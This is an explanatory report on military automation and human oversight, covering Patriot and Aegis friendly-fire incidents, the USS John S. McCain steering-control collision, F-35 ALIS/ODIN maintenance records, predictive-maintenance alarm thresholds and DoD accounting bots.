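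Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was against a friend, even though there was only about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. The same arithmetic applied to the model that flagged failing trucks. A reliability requirement for such a system has to specify the mix of friends and enemies it will meet. The Board pointed out that the batteries' possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

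The Board identified three main shortfalls. Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems shared too little information, leaving a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war the crews were fighting. The Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

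### Would better training have been enough?

Hawley puts most of the blame on how the Army prepared people for automation. Drills taught crews to carry out procedures by rote, and units treated completing the drills as proof of readiness. Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to know how the software reaches its results and when to doubt them. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A requirement for human control can then amount to no more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

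Hawley has a personal stake in this argument, since he had warned the Army, by his account without effect. But he drafted a paper on the dangers of automating air defense in 1992, before the accidents, and a senior member of the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error well, but not how many will occur or when.

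Ding disagrees about the remedy. With a faulty IFF system and about a minute to decide, even experienced operators would have had little basis for overruling the computer. Ding blames a development process that let users comment only when the design was nearly finished. Operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training.

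The Tornado case supports both. Narrower classification criteria might have prevented the alarm, whoever was on duty. Crews who knew about this fault would also have had a reason to hesitate, and telling them would have been far easier than redesigning the software. In the case of the false ballistic missile, training could have taught the director what "ready" meant in automatic mode, but a clear warning on the display would have relied less on memory.

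General Michael Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory for help after the war, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Training can do little about the boredom, which is the vigilance problem Bainbridge had described 20 years earlier.

### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships and can also fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services run them. Aegis divides automation into separate settings, called doctrines, that a crew can activate individually or together:

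| Task given to the computer | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify tracks | One automatic identification mode | Separate settings to send IFF queries within a chosen area, assign identities and remove false tracks such as weather |
| Pick out threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fire unless a person intervenes | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

A ship's commander can therefore automate the IFF queries while keeping identification manual. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The Navy also assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track and trains them to expect faults. A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to have other aircraft investigate.

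Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's organization favored decisions by the machine, while the Navy's favored decisions by people. The evidence that the Navy's approach is safer is weak. The same 1991 manual said that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," so a sailor following it might also have fired on the Tornado.

In 1988 the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew reported it as descending toward them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had about four minutes between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The display didn't show rate of climb, so operators had to work it out by comparing altitudes. Ding found that an engineer on the project had pushed hard for that indicator. Because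 the computer was right, more skepticism toward it would have made this accident more likely.

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The circumstances closely resembled those of the Tornado shootdown. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at the ships, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship missile. The cruiser's IFF was faulty, and the sailors on duty did not know it. The data link that should have shown them friendly aircraft had repeatedly failed.

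The ship had operated with its carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot, so a person made the choice. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," almost five minutes passed without a ceasefire order from the officer overseeing the battle. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and found that the IFF problem extended well beyond one cruiser.

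The Army's and Navy's jobs also differ too much to compare fairly. A Patriot battery defending troops against ballistic missiles may have a minute to respond and a poor radio link. An Aegis cruiser has a larger team and usually belongs to a group of ships and aircraft, although it too may face a fast missile. A handful of accidents cannot show which service has the lower error rate without a count of the tracks each judged correctly. The comparison better supports a narrower claim, that commanders need settings they can match to the threat. Such settings would have been useful in Iraq, where crews needed fast automatic fire against ballistic missiles and much more caution about anything that might be an aircraft.

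### What the Army changed

As a first remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so the restriction's effect on missile defense was never tested. The Air Force still held firing authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

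The Army also added oversight to its engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications and showing them how to check them. Hawley thought perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. In tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether these errors had become less common.

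Personnel rules may matter as much as software. *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Army planned to combine its air and missile defense jobs into a single specialty from October 1, 2026. The change could give the Army more flexibility in staffing batteries, but it would not solve the problem Hawley described unless soldiers also stay at the controls long enough to become experts.

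Hawley still supports using automatic mode against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who insist on approving each shot. Such an attack is no longer a remote possibility. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* reports that Army air defenders are in the largest air and missile defense fight in US history. Putting a person at the trigger does not prevent friendly fire either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that suspicion fell on at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet when the United States lost three F-15Es on March 2, 2026, during its war with Iran.

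## The USS John S. McCain collision in 2017: one fleet, several steering systems

The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained on the equipment they operated, but on August 21, 2017, two of the three sailors at the steering console of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had come from a ship with different controls. Less than five minutes after the captain ordered them to divide the controls differently, the *McCain* turned across the bow of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

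The controls belonged to the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), built by the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues described it in a December 2019 investigation for the news organization ProPublica as a set of touchscreens for steering and propulsion, linked to radar and digital maps. A destroyer's bridge could be crowded with a dozen or more sailors, but the Navy expected the new system to let as few as three navigate the ship. The Navy could refit only three or four destroyers a year, and Northrop Grumman kept changing the design, so controls differed from ship to ship. The *McCain* received its version in 2016.

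Steering a warship is a short workflow. An officer gives an order, a helmsman turns the wheel, and either the helmsman or a second sailor sets the speed. The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS) left those jobs to people but put software between the crew and the machinery. The software determined which station's wheel controlled the rudders and which station's throttles controlled the propellers.

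### How control passed between stations

Sailors could steer the *McCain* from several places, including the helm and lee helm, which were neighboring stations on the bridge, and aft steering, a compartment at the stern. Only one station had control at a time. In the normal computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering from one to the other.

Backup manual mode removed the requirement that the helmsman agree before another station took the steering. The software automatically offered steering to the other stations, and any of them could take it. This makes sense in a battle, because if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors at the stern need to steer without waiting for approval. But on an intact bridge, one sailor could take the steering by accident. The main sign that this had happened was a small box of green text naming the station in control,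 in type slightly larger than a word processor's usual 12-point.

Transferring speed control between stations could also make the ship turn unexpectedly. The ship had two propeller shafts, port (left) and starboard (right). Normally their throttles were "ganged", so that moving one on the screen moved the other. To hand speed control to another station, a sailor had to transfer each shaft separately through a drop-down menu. The throttles could become unlinked during the transfer, and someone then had to tick a small checkbox to gang them again. Otherwise, lowering one throttle slowed only one propeller, and the ship turned toward that side. The Navy's manual did not mention the checkbox, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*.

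The helm and aft steering each had a large red emergency button that transferred steering control to the station where someone pressed it. Many of the *McCain*'s sailors believed the button sent control to aft steering.

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often ran the ship in backup mode because the IBNS raised so many false alarms. It issued 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about steering, and technicians usually responded by rebooting it. Sanchez and two other captains in Japan had agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. This was disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and a reasonable response to the repeated alerts. But Sanchez did not clearly understand that backup mode removed a protection as well as the functions he distrusted.

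### From 5:19 to 5:24 a.m.

Sanchez ordered backup mode at 4:36 a.m., after another false alarm. By 5:19 the *McCain* was overtaking other ships at about 20 knots. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had steered the ship alone only six times and was having trouble controlling course and speed at the same time. Sanchez ordered the crew to move speed control to Dontrius Mitchell at the lee helm. They had not planned the change and had seldom practiced it.

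The timeline below comes from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. A falling course number means the ship was turning left, toward the tanker.

| Time | Event | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm takes steering and the rudders center | About 230° |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes the port shaft | |
| 5:21:00 | Bordeaux reports a loss of steering | 229° |
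| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes the starboard shaft | 216° |
| 5:22:07 | The port shaft starts to slow, but the starboard shaft does not | |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | 195° |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes control back | |
| 5:23:24 | Mitchell matches the two throttles | 183° |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | |
| 5:23:58 | The *Alnic MC* hits the port side | |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, concluded that a sailor had transferred steering unintentionally, probably from the lee helm. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* lists the agency's 27 findings. Nobody established what the sailor pressed. Bordeaux, Mitchell and their supervisor, Anthony Gillilan, all denied touching anything that could have transferred steering, but the system's logs showed no malfunction.

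Bordeaux had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so when the rudders centered, the ship began to drift left. The steering still worked from the next station, but when he turned his wheel he got no response and called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do.

The emergency interrupted the transfer of the second shaft. By the time the lee helm controlled both shafts, the throttles were no longer ganged, or linked to move together. Mitchell remembered checking the box to gang them, but according to the logs the shafts kept operating separately. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller stayed at its old speed for more than a minute, and in about half a minute the ship's rate of turn rose from 0.25 to 0.41 degrees per second.

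An indicator showed Sanchez that the rudders were centered, but the ship was plainly turning. He and the second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had given so much trouble before, and nobody checked how Mitchell was carrying out the speed orders. Repeated false alarms had primed the officers to believe the steering had failed and to look for the failure in the wrong place.

According to the NTSB, the crew would have regained steering and probably avoided the collision if someone had pressed the red button on the bridge as soon as Bordeaux called out. Miller and colleagues report that a sailor did press it, but two minutes late and while trying to send control to aft steering. Aft steering had just taken control, and pressing the button took it away. Professional Mariner reports that nobody on the bridge ever pressed the button. In both accounts, the crew misunderstood their main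 emergency control. During the exchange of control, aft steering briefly swung the rudders hard to the left.

A reliability test that counted only malfunctions would have recorded none in those five minutes, because the *McCain*'s controls worked as their designers intended. A reliability requirement for such a system therefore has to cover the sailors using it as well as the software.

### Nobody on board could check the new arrivals

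Mitchell and Gillilan had served on the USS *Antietam*, a cruiser without the IBNS. When the *Antietam* ran aground in early 2017, the Navy sent them to the *McCain* to fill vacancies. Gillilan got no formal training on the new controls. He told investigators that his peers had given him only a brief, informal run-through.

Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training the helmsmen, accepted the *Antietam* sailors' earlier qualifications so they could start work quickly. Butler himself had received at most an hour of instruction on the IBNS. The written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and the manual on board was three years out of date.

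According to the NTSB report, as quoted by TechSpot, permanent members of the crew also misunderstood the system, not just the transferred sailors, which indicated "a more fundamental issue" with training and qualification. Bordeaux, who had never served on another ship, said he did not understand many of the functions on the screen. The Navy found that even the most senior officer responsible for the training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering. The *McCain* may therefore have had no one who knew the system well enough to test the *Antietam* sailors on it.

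The way the Navy adopted the system had made such gaps likely. Shipbuilders had no specification for how to lay out a bridge, Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Commanders had waived the requirement for the *McCain* to carry a technician with specialized IBNS training because they were short of staff. The Navy's database for tracking faults in major ship systems had no report mentioning the IBNS until 2018, although the *McCain*'s officers had designated it a major problem in March 2017. Officials who relied on the database would have seen no reason to stop installing the system.

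### The safety board blamed the Navy, and the Navy blamed the crew

According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The board listed the use of backup mode, the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, and the team's failure to follow emergency procedures as contributing factors. It also found that the touchscreen design made the operators' errors more likely, but did not include this in its statement of probable cause.

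The board made seven recommendations to the Navy:

- Operate destroyers with the IBNS in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency.
- Write procedures for shifting steering and thrust between all bridge stations.
- Explain in the technical manuals how to gang and ungang the throttles.
- Require helmsmen, lee helmsmen and their supervisors to demonstrate proficiency in every function, including transfers.
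- Follow an established marine design standard when modernizing complex controls.
- Apply international rest standards to crews.
- Remind crews to use the radio for safe navigation.

The first recommendation is a rule about when to automate, and it reverses the rule Sanchez and the other captains had worked out for themselves. The board understood the risk better because it knew what backup mode removed. But captains will find the rule hard to follow if the computer-assisted mode keeps raising false alarms. The proficiency requirement is the most useful for deciding what operators must understand, because an examiner can watch a sailor transfer both shafts and see whether the throttles end up ganged.

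The Navy emphasized other failings, concluding in *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) that the collision "resulted primarily from complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance." Sanchez had rejected advice from senior officers to post the Sea and Anchor Detail, a larger team with specially qualified ship handlers, before entering the strait. Navy investigators thought a collision would have been unlikely with that team in place. Sanchez had wanted the crew to get another hour of sleep, and the NTSB did find that the bridge team, and Mitchell in particular, were acutely fatigued.

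The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Butler pleaded guilty to the same offense, partly for failing to understand the system well enough to teach it. The Navy also removed five senior commanders above Sanchez, four of them admirals. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the IBNS.

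The Navy's view has some merit, since other destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident and the *McCain*'s crew never radioed a warning to nearby ships. But the same Navy statement acknowledged that no one on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console in a steering emergency. Complacency might explain why one sailor had not learned the controls, but it does not easily explain why the whole bridge team had not.

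Another Navy review came closer to the board's position. It found that designers tended to add automation to save money, for example by reducing crews, "without considering the effect to operators" trained on older equipment. That is almost exactly what Parasuraman and Riley meant by abuse. After the collision, the Navy ordered destroyer captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the IBNS. Sanchez had given the same order at 5:19. In 2018 the Navy also required captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls, a precaution that had been missing.

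### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on every destroyer with touchscreen controls. Its survey of the fleet after the collisions had found that sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Galinis put the touchscreens in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should" and called the throttles "probably the number-one feedback from the fleet."

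A survey of preferences is weaker evidence than a trial that counts errors, since people often prefer what they already know. But the NTSB had an independent reason to agree with the sailors. It wrote in its report, quoted by Task & Purpose, that physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback" and make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. A pair of levers would probably have exposed Mitchell's mistake, but would not have helped with the unnoticed transfer of steering, which depended on backup mode and a tiny label.

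The Navy scheduled the first refit, on the USS *Ramage*, for the summer of 2020, after testing the new hardware and software and preparing the training. In December 2019 it planned to convert 32 existing destroyers over seven years, which would take the work to about the end of 2026, and to fit the improved controls on new ships. Those figures date from before the first installation, so they don't show how many ships were completed.

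Crews with new throttles still need to check who has control. Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a lessons sheet that cites the *McCain*, describes a near miss in which helmsmen took over the watch without verifying the status of the steering and engines. Because the refit is gradual, destroyers with old and new controls also serve side by side for years. In 2019 Navy engineers were trying to make displays more alike within each class of ship, so that a sailor would find the heading in the same place on every screen, but they were not attempting this across the whole fleet. A sailor moving from a cruiser to a destroyer, as Mitchell had, could therefore face unfamiliar controls and would depend on the new captain's certification to catch any gap in training.

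## Aircraft and vehicle maintenance: the F-35 logistics system and failure prediction

Maintenance and supply look like some of the safest military work to automate, because mechanics usually have time to inspect a part and most wrong orders cost only money. The US military has tried it on a large scale with the F-35, a stealth fighter flown by the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to manage the jet's maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training records. By 2019, some squadrons were regularly flying jets that ALIS had marked unfit.

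### From a fault code to a cleared aircraft

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes ALIS as a single system with more than 65 applications. A repair should go roughly as follows:

1. During a flight, the aircraft saves fault codes and other data to a removable memory device known as the "brick".
2. After landing, a maintainer puts the brick into a reader, which loads the maintenance data onto the squadron's server.
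3. Maintainers open the job on a rugged laptop, look up the repair instructions and record their work.
4. If they need a part, they order it through ALIS from a pool of spares that all F-35 operators share.
5. Some parts come with an electronic record of their history and remaining hours of life. That record has to be in ALIS once the part is on the aircraft.
6. ALIS checks the records. If none is missing, the aircraft is electronically "complete", which F-35 policy requires before a squadron clears it for flight.

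According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, ALIS was originally supposed to relay the condition of each jet's systems to the ground in near-real time and predict which parts would fail.

On the Army truck, a supervisor inspected the finished repair as the last check. ALIS adds a check that uses only the records, so a clerical error can ground an airworthy aircraft.

### Bad records and lost hours

GAO's auditors visited five of the ten US bases with F-35s. Users at all five said that ALIS had become faster, but that its part records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. One base had between zero and 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019. Many parts arrived without a record. GAO cites a DoD Inspector General audit, which found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one location in June 2018 had none.

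Staff at all five bases therefore kept their own records of things like inspection deadlines. Staff at one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, or about three to five full-time jobs. An Air Force base had 20 people working full time on tracking ALIS problems and pressing the contractor to fix them, although ALIS was supposed to reduce the number of people needed to support the jet.

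Waiting for fixes also kept jets on the ground. Users had to send each problem to the contractor and could not search for answers other squadrons had received. One base lost 9,262 aircraft-hours in a year to these waits, or 9 percent of the possible total. Two bases that tracked all groundings caused by ALIS reported losses of 2 percent and 0.5 percent.

The figures from those two bases leave out every jet that a commander chose to fly despite a warning. A base that ignored ALIS completely would report no lost hours, so a low number could mean either that the data was good or that commanders often overrode the warnings.

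Nobody knew how much ALIS was hurting the fleet as a whole, because program statistics counted the groundings it caused as supply or maintenance problems. In fiscal year 2019, F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 59.5 percent of the time, against a minimum target of 75 percent. GAO had earlier attributed poor availability largely to a shortage of spare parts.

### Why squadrons overrode ALIS

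Overriding ALIS was disuse of automation, but it was often reasonable because users had good evidence for distrusting the system. Maintainers frequently knew that a part was safe and that they had installed it correctly, which meant the warning came from a bad record. Squadron leaders could then accept the risk and let the jet fly. At one base, they commonly did this for aircraft with more than 20 inaccurate or missing records each.

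A real warning looks much like the false ones. If a jet already has 20 warnings from bad records, a part that has reached the end of its life only adds a 21st. Users told GAO that squadrons could ignore a legitimate alert as a result, and that staff could overlook something critical in a spreadsheet. A missing record can also be harmful, because a mechanic can see whether a part is properly installed but not how many hours it has flown.

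Squadrons' practices for overriding the system varied by location and type of part. One commander generally required maintainers to fix the data before a flight, but told GAO that in wartime the squadron would fly with bad data and accept the risk. The check would then be weakest when the jets were most likely to be in heavy use. Training did little to standardize these practices, since it consisted mostly of slides and people learned the system on the job. Users at one base said colleagues had developed their own ways of operating it.

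F-35 maintainers had time to examine the aircraft and had learned from experience to doubt the software, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado trusted their software and had only about a minute to check it. Trusting ALIS too much would mainly have reduced flying time, because the errors that users described tended to ground jets that were fit to fly. Distrusting it took up thousands of working hours and weakened a safety check. Telling maintainers to trust ALIS more would not have helped while the records were still wrong.

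### ODIN, the replacement

In 2020 the DoD began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). ALIS applications had separate databases that sometimes conflicted. According to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Alis/Odin* page, ODIN will have a new integrated data environment, cloud software and applications designed around their users.

The F-35 Joint Program Office fielded the new hardware first, with 14 sets delivered between July 2021 and January 2022. They were smaller and lighter than the old servers and, Inside Defense reported, could run both ALIS and the future ODIN applications. The program originally expected to start fielding the new software in 2022 but later moved the first deliveries to 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025*. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed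 Martin received a $47.6 million order that included work on it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software* (2026).

ODIN has a standard to meet, which ALIS lacked for most of its life. ALIS testers compared each version with the one before, for example on how long a screen took to load, but could not judge whether any version was good enough because the DoD had never defined "good enough". GAO asked for performance measures in 2014. GAO reports that in April 2026 the DoD showed it had them, including targets for how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks and measures linked to aircraft availability. GAO has closed its recommendations from the 2020 report, though its update does not include scores for ODIN.

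GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 decline on scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets that arrived unable to perform missions because of software delays, and did not mention ALIS or ODIN. In one respect, the program had too little automation. The program office said that maintainers had reordered parts only after stocks ran out, although they had data to forecast when to order.

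More automated ordering would still need accurate inventories. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, found that records in the separate system the DoD uses to account for F-35 parts were outdated, inaccurate and incomplete. The program has about 26 million parts worth roughly $31 billion, and its officials think that value is probably too low (Losey, *New Report*, 2026). About 17,000 parts worth $1.3 billion were missing from the system, and the contractors' records of them may also be wrong (Cook, *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*, 2026). The program office plans to restore the fleet with $13.7 billion in extra funding, over half of it for parts and repair materials. Without accurate records, it could buy parts it already owns.

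### Predicting a failure

ALIS mostly dealt with parts that had already failed or reached a fixed limit, while predictive maintenance tries to find parts that are about to fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) illustrates the difference with a tire. A mechanic can replace it after it bursts, or on a schedule, such as every 30,000 miles or three years. With predictive maintenance, the mechanic replaces it when sensor readings and past data indicate that that particular tire is wearing out.

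A sensor on a helicopter might measure vibration in a gearbox. Maintainers transfer the readings to a computer, where a model compares them with readings from gearboxes that later failed. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, the software issues a prompt, and someone has to decide whether to replace a gearbox that still works.

Monitoring has caught some serious faults in military aircraft and vehicles. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy estimated that it had avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing cracked bearings and other faulty parts on its H-1 helicopters. On one Marine Corps truck, monitoring found a critical fault that the dashboard warning light had not shown.

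These are the services' own accounts, and it is hard to prove that an accident would otherwise have happened. Army aircraft officials told GAO that they lacked enough historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. Opening up removed parts can help, since a cracked bearing is good evidence that the prompt to remove the part was right.

### False alarms and missed failures

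Suppose the Army monitors 2,010 gearboxes, and 10 of them will fail within a month. Its analysts can choose between two thresholds:

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 9 | 6 |
| Failures missed | 1 | 4 |
| Healthy gearboxes flagged | 100 (5%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Total prompts | 109 | 8 |
| Share of prompts that are correct | 8% | 75% |

If mechanics replace every gearbox that the model flags, the sensitive threshold prevents three more failures but causes 98 more needless replacements. That threshold is worth using if a failure does more than about 33 times as much harm as a needless replacement, which is plausible for a gearbox whose failure could bring down a helicopter but probably not true for a truck's starter motor.

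Mechanics may not act on every prompt from the sensitive version, though, since about 11 out of 12 are wrong. If they act on a random half, they will prevent an average of 4.5 failures, fewer than the six they would prevent by following every prompt from the strict version. The sensitive version prevents more failures only if they act on more than two-thirds of its prompts. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how mechanics respond to it, which testers can learn only by trying it with them.

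A quick inspection can make false alarms much easier to tolerate. If a mechanic can rule out a fault in an hour, a false alarm wastes only that hour and doesn't lead to the replacement of a working gearbox.

GAO cites an airline's claim that more than 95 percent of its prompts were valid. To reach 95 percent while catching nine failures, the model in this example could wrongly flag no more than about one healthy gearbox in 4,200. An airline could also reach that figure by flagging only the most obvious faults and missing the rest. A reliability requirement for failure prediction should therefore cover both missed failures and false alarms.

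In the Navy's first shipboard trial of failure prediction, on the destroyer USS *Mason*, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on prompts more often. The Navy made both changes at once, so the trial did not measure how much each one helped. But coaching alone would have taught sailors to follow prompts from faulty algorithms.

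Mechanics have other reasons to ignore a prompt. Officials from all four services told GAO that overworked staff hesitate to work on something that isn't broken yet. Mechanics also may not have the part they need. When GAO visited, the Air Force had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tanker aircraft.

### Two decades of slow adoption

The DoD first told the services to develop predictive maintenance in 2002, and in 2007 it directed them to use it on existing weapons where feasible and beneficial. Its current guidance calls for the services to analyze costs and benefits before adding predictive maintenance to an existing weapon. The DoD therefore does have a rule about when to automate in this area, though it leaves the services to judge what counts as beneficial.

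GAO found that the services had relied on pilot projects and ad hoc choices instead of applying the rule systematically. The Navy chose the *Mason* from among similar destroyers because it was due for an overhaul, which made installing sensors easier. The Air Force chose the KC-135 and the B-1 bomber partly because the people responsible for maintaining them wanted to try predictive maintenance. Enthusiastic users are useful in a trial, but their results may not carry over to more skeptical units.

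Progress was also uneven. By 2022 the Army had put the technology on all of its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, while the Marine Corps had begun its first trial on wheeled vehicles, using 20 of them, only in 2020. No service regularly replaced parts based on predictions, and only the Navy had developed measures specifically for judging the results.

This history supports the DoD's argument that delay carries risks too. The DOD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* warned that the department could miss chances to cut costs and make more weapons available. If the Army is right about the Apache gearbox, slow adoption may also have led to the loss of aircraft or lives. But approving software faster would remove few of the main obstacles officials described, which were unclear leadership, doubts about the predictions,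 and shortages of staff, parts and equipment.

GAO made 16 recommendations in December 2022, four for each service. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine, according to GAO:

| Service | Put one organization in charge | Write a full plan | Set measures and goals | Monitor and report results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Done | Done | Open | Open |
| Marine Corps | Done | Open | Open | Open |
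| Navy | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Air Force | Done | Done | Open | Open |

The Army has said it may develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force had expected to finish its own by December 2025 but had not updated GAO by January 2026. Six of the seven open items concern measuring or reporting results. Without those results, a mechanic prompted to replace a working gearbox has little basis for deciding whether to trust the prompt.

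## Accounting bots and machine classification of secret documents

The DoD has used accounting bots since at least 2018. Bookkeeping is one of the easier jobs to automate safely because an accountant who doubts a bot's entry can check another ledger, while a mechanic who doubts a prediction about a gearbox may have to take it apart. Deciding which documents are secret also involves huge volumes of paperwork, but no second record contains the right answer, and a wrong marking can go unnoticed for years. In October 2026, the DoD ordered a trial of AI for classification.

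### What a scripted accounting bot does

Suppose the Army has paid for brake parts, but its ledger doesn't show which order the payment belongs to. A typical bot would handle the payment like this:

1. It logs in to the payment system and opens the next unmatched payment.
2. It copies the contract number, invoice number and amount.
3. It logs in to the ledger and searches for an order with the same numbers.
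4. If exactly one order matches and the amounts agree, it posts an entry linking the two and saves copies of both records.
5. If no order matches, several do, or the amounts differ, it posts nothing and adds the payment to a list for an accountant.
6. It records what it did and opens the next payment.

The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which keeps many of the DoD's books, began using bots in January 2019. According to Rocking Robots, the bots search using information that employees enter but do not interpret what they find. DVIDS's *Robotics Team recognized with award* describes twelve "attended" bots, which run alongside an employee, and credits them with shifting nearly 10,000 hours to more valuable work. The Defense Logistics Agency let most of its bots run unattended, which saves more labor but leaves nobody watching when a bot goes wrong.

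Much of the saving from accounting bots comes from having them fetch documents. Before the 2018 audit, accountants at the Defense Information Systems Agency had to pull information from many separate systems before starting their analysis, according to Route Fifty's *Lessons from DISA's RPA pilot* (2018). The agency tested bots for that job and ended the pilot with a race between a person and a bot.

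Scripted bots work poorly on the payments that are hardest to match. Intelligent Automation Network's *The DoD Goes Digital* describes a later tool that added machine learning to correct mismatches as well as find them. Such a tool, like AI agents that analyze financial data, produces a guess in cases where a script would stop.

### How automatable the DoD's jobs looked in 2017

The Defense Business Board, a panel of corporate leaders that advises the DoD, estimated in *Implications of Technology on the Future Workforce* how much of various occupations software could take over. Bookkeeping and data entry ranked highest, at 86 percent. The estimates for other occupations were 69 percent for paralegals, 52 for air traffic controllers, 22 for human resources specialists, 16 for interpreters, and 5 for directors of religious activities.

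The Board estimated these figures by matching military jobs to the Department of Labor's standard occupations and looking up those occupations in a 2016 McKinsey Global Institute study, without observing anyone at work. It relied on this method because it could find no internal DoD analysis of which tasks automation might do better, and very little data on how people spent their workdays.

The percentages describe what was technically possible to automate, regardless of how serious an error would be, so air traffic controllers could score more than twice as high as human resources specialists. They also predate modern language models, which have made the interpreters' score look far too low.

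The Board advised that the best candidates for bots were processes that were labor-intensive, repetitive and prone to human error, but it did not recommend automating every process with a high score. It reported that about two-thirds of private companies' automation attempts had serious setbacks or failed, often because managers had picked a process that didn't need automating. The Board's criteria are useful for screening office work, but they don't include whether anyone would notice a mistake.

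Even a successful automation project can leave employees with a lot of work. One healthcare company in the study handled nearly 1.7 million insurance claims a day and sent 92 percent of them through an automated clearinghouse. Software settled three-quarters of those, leaving about 390,000 a day for employees.

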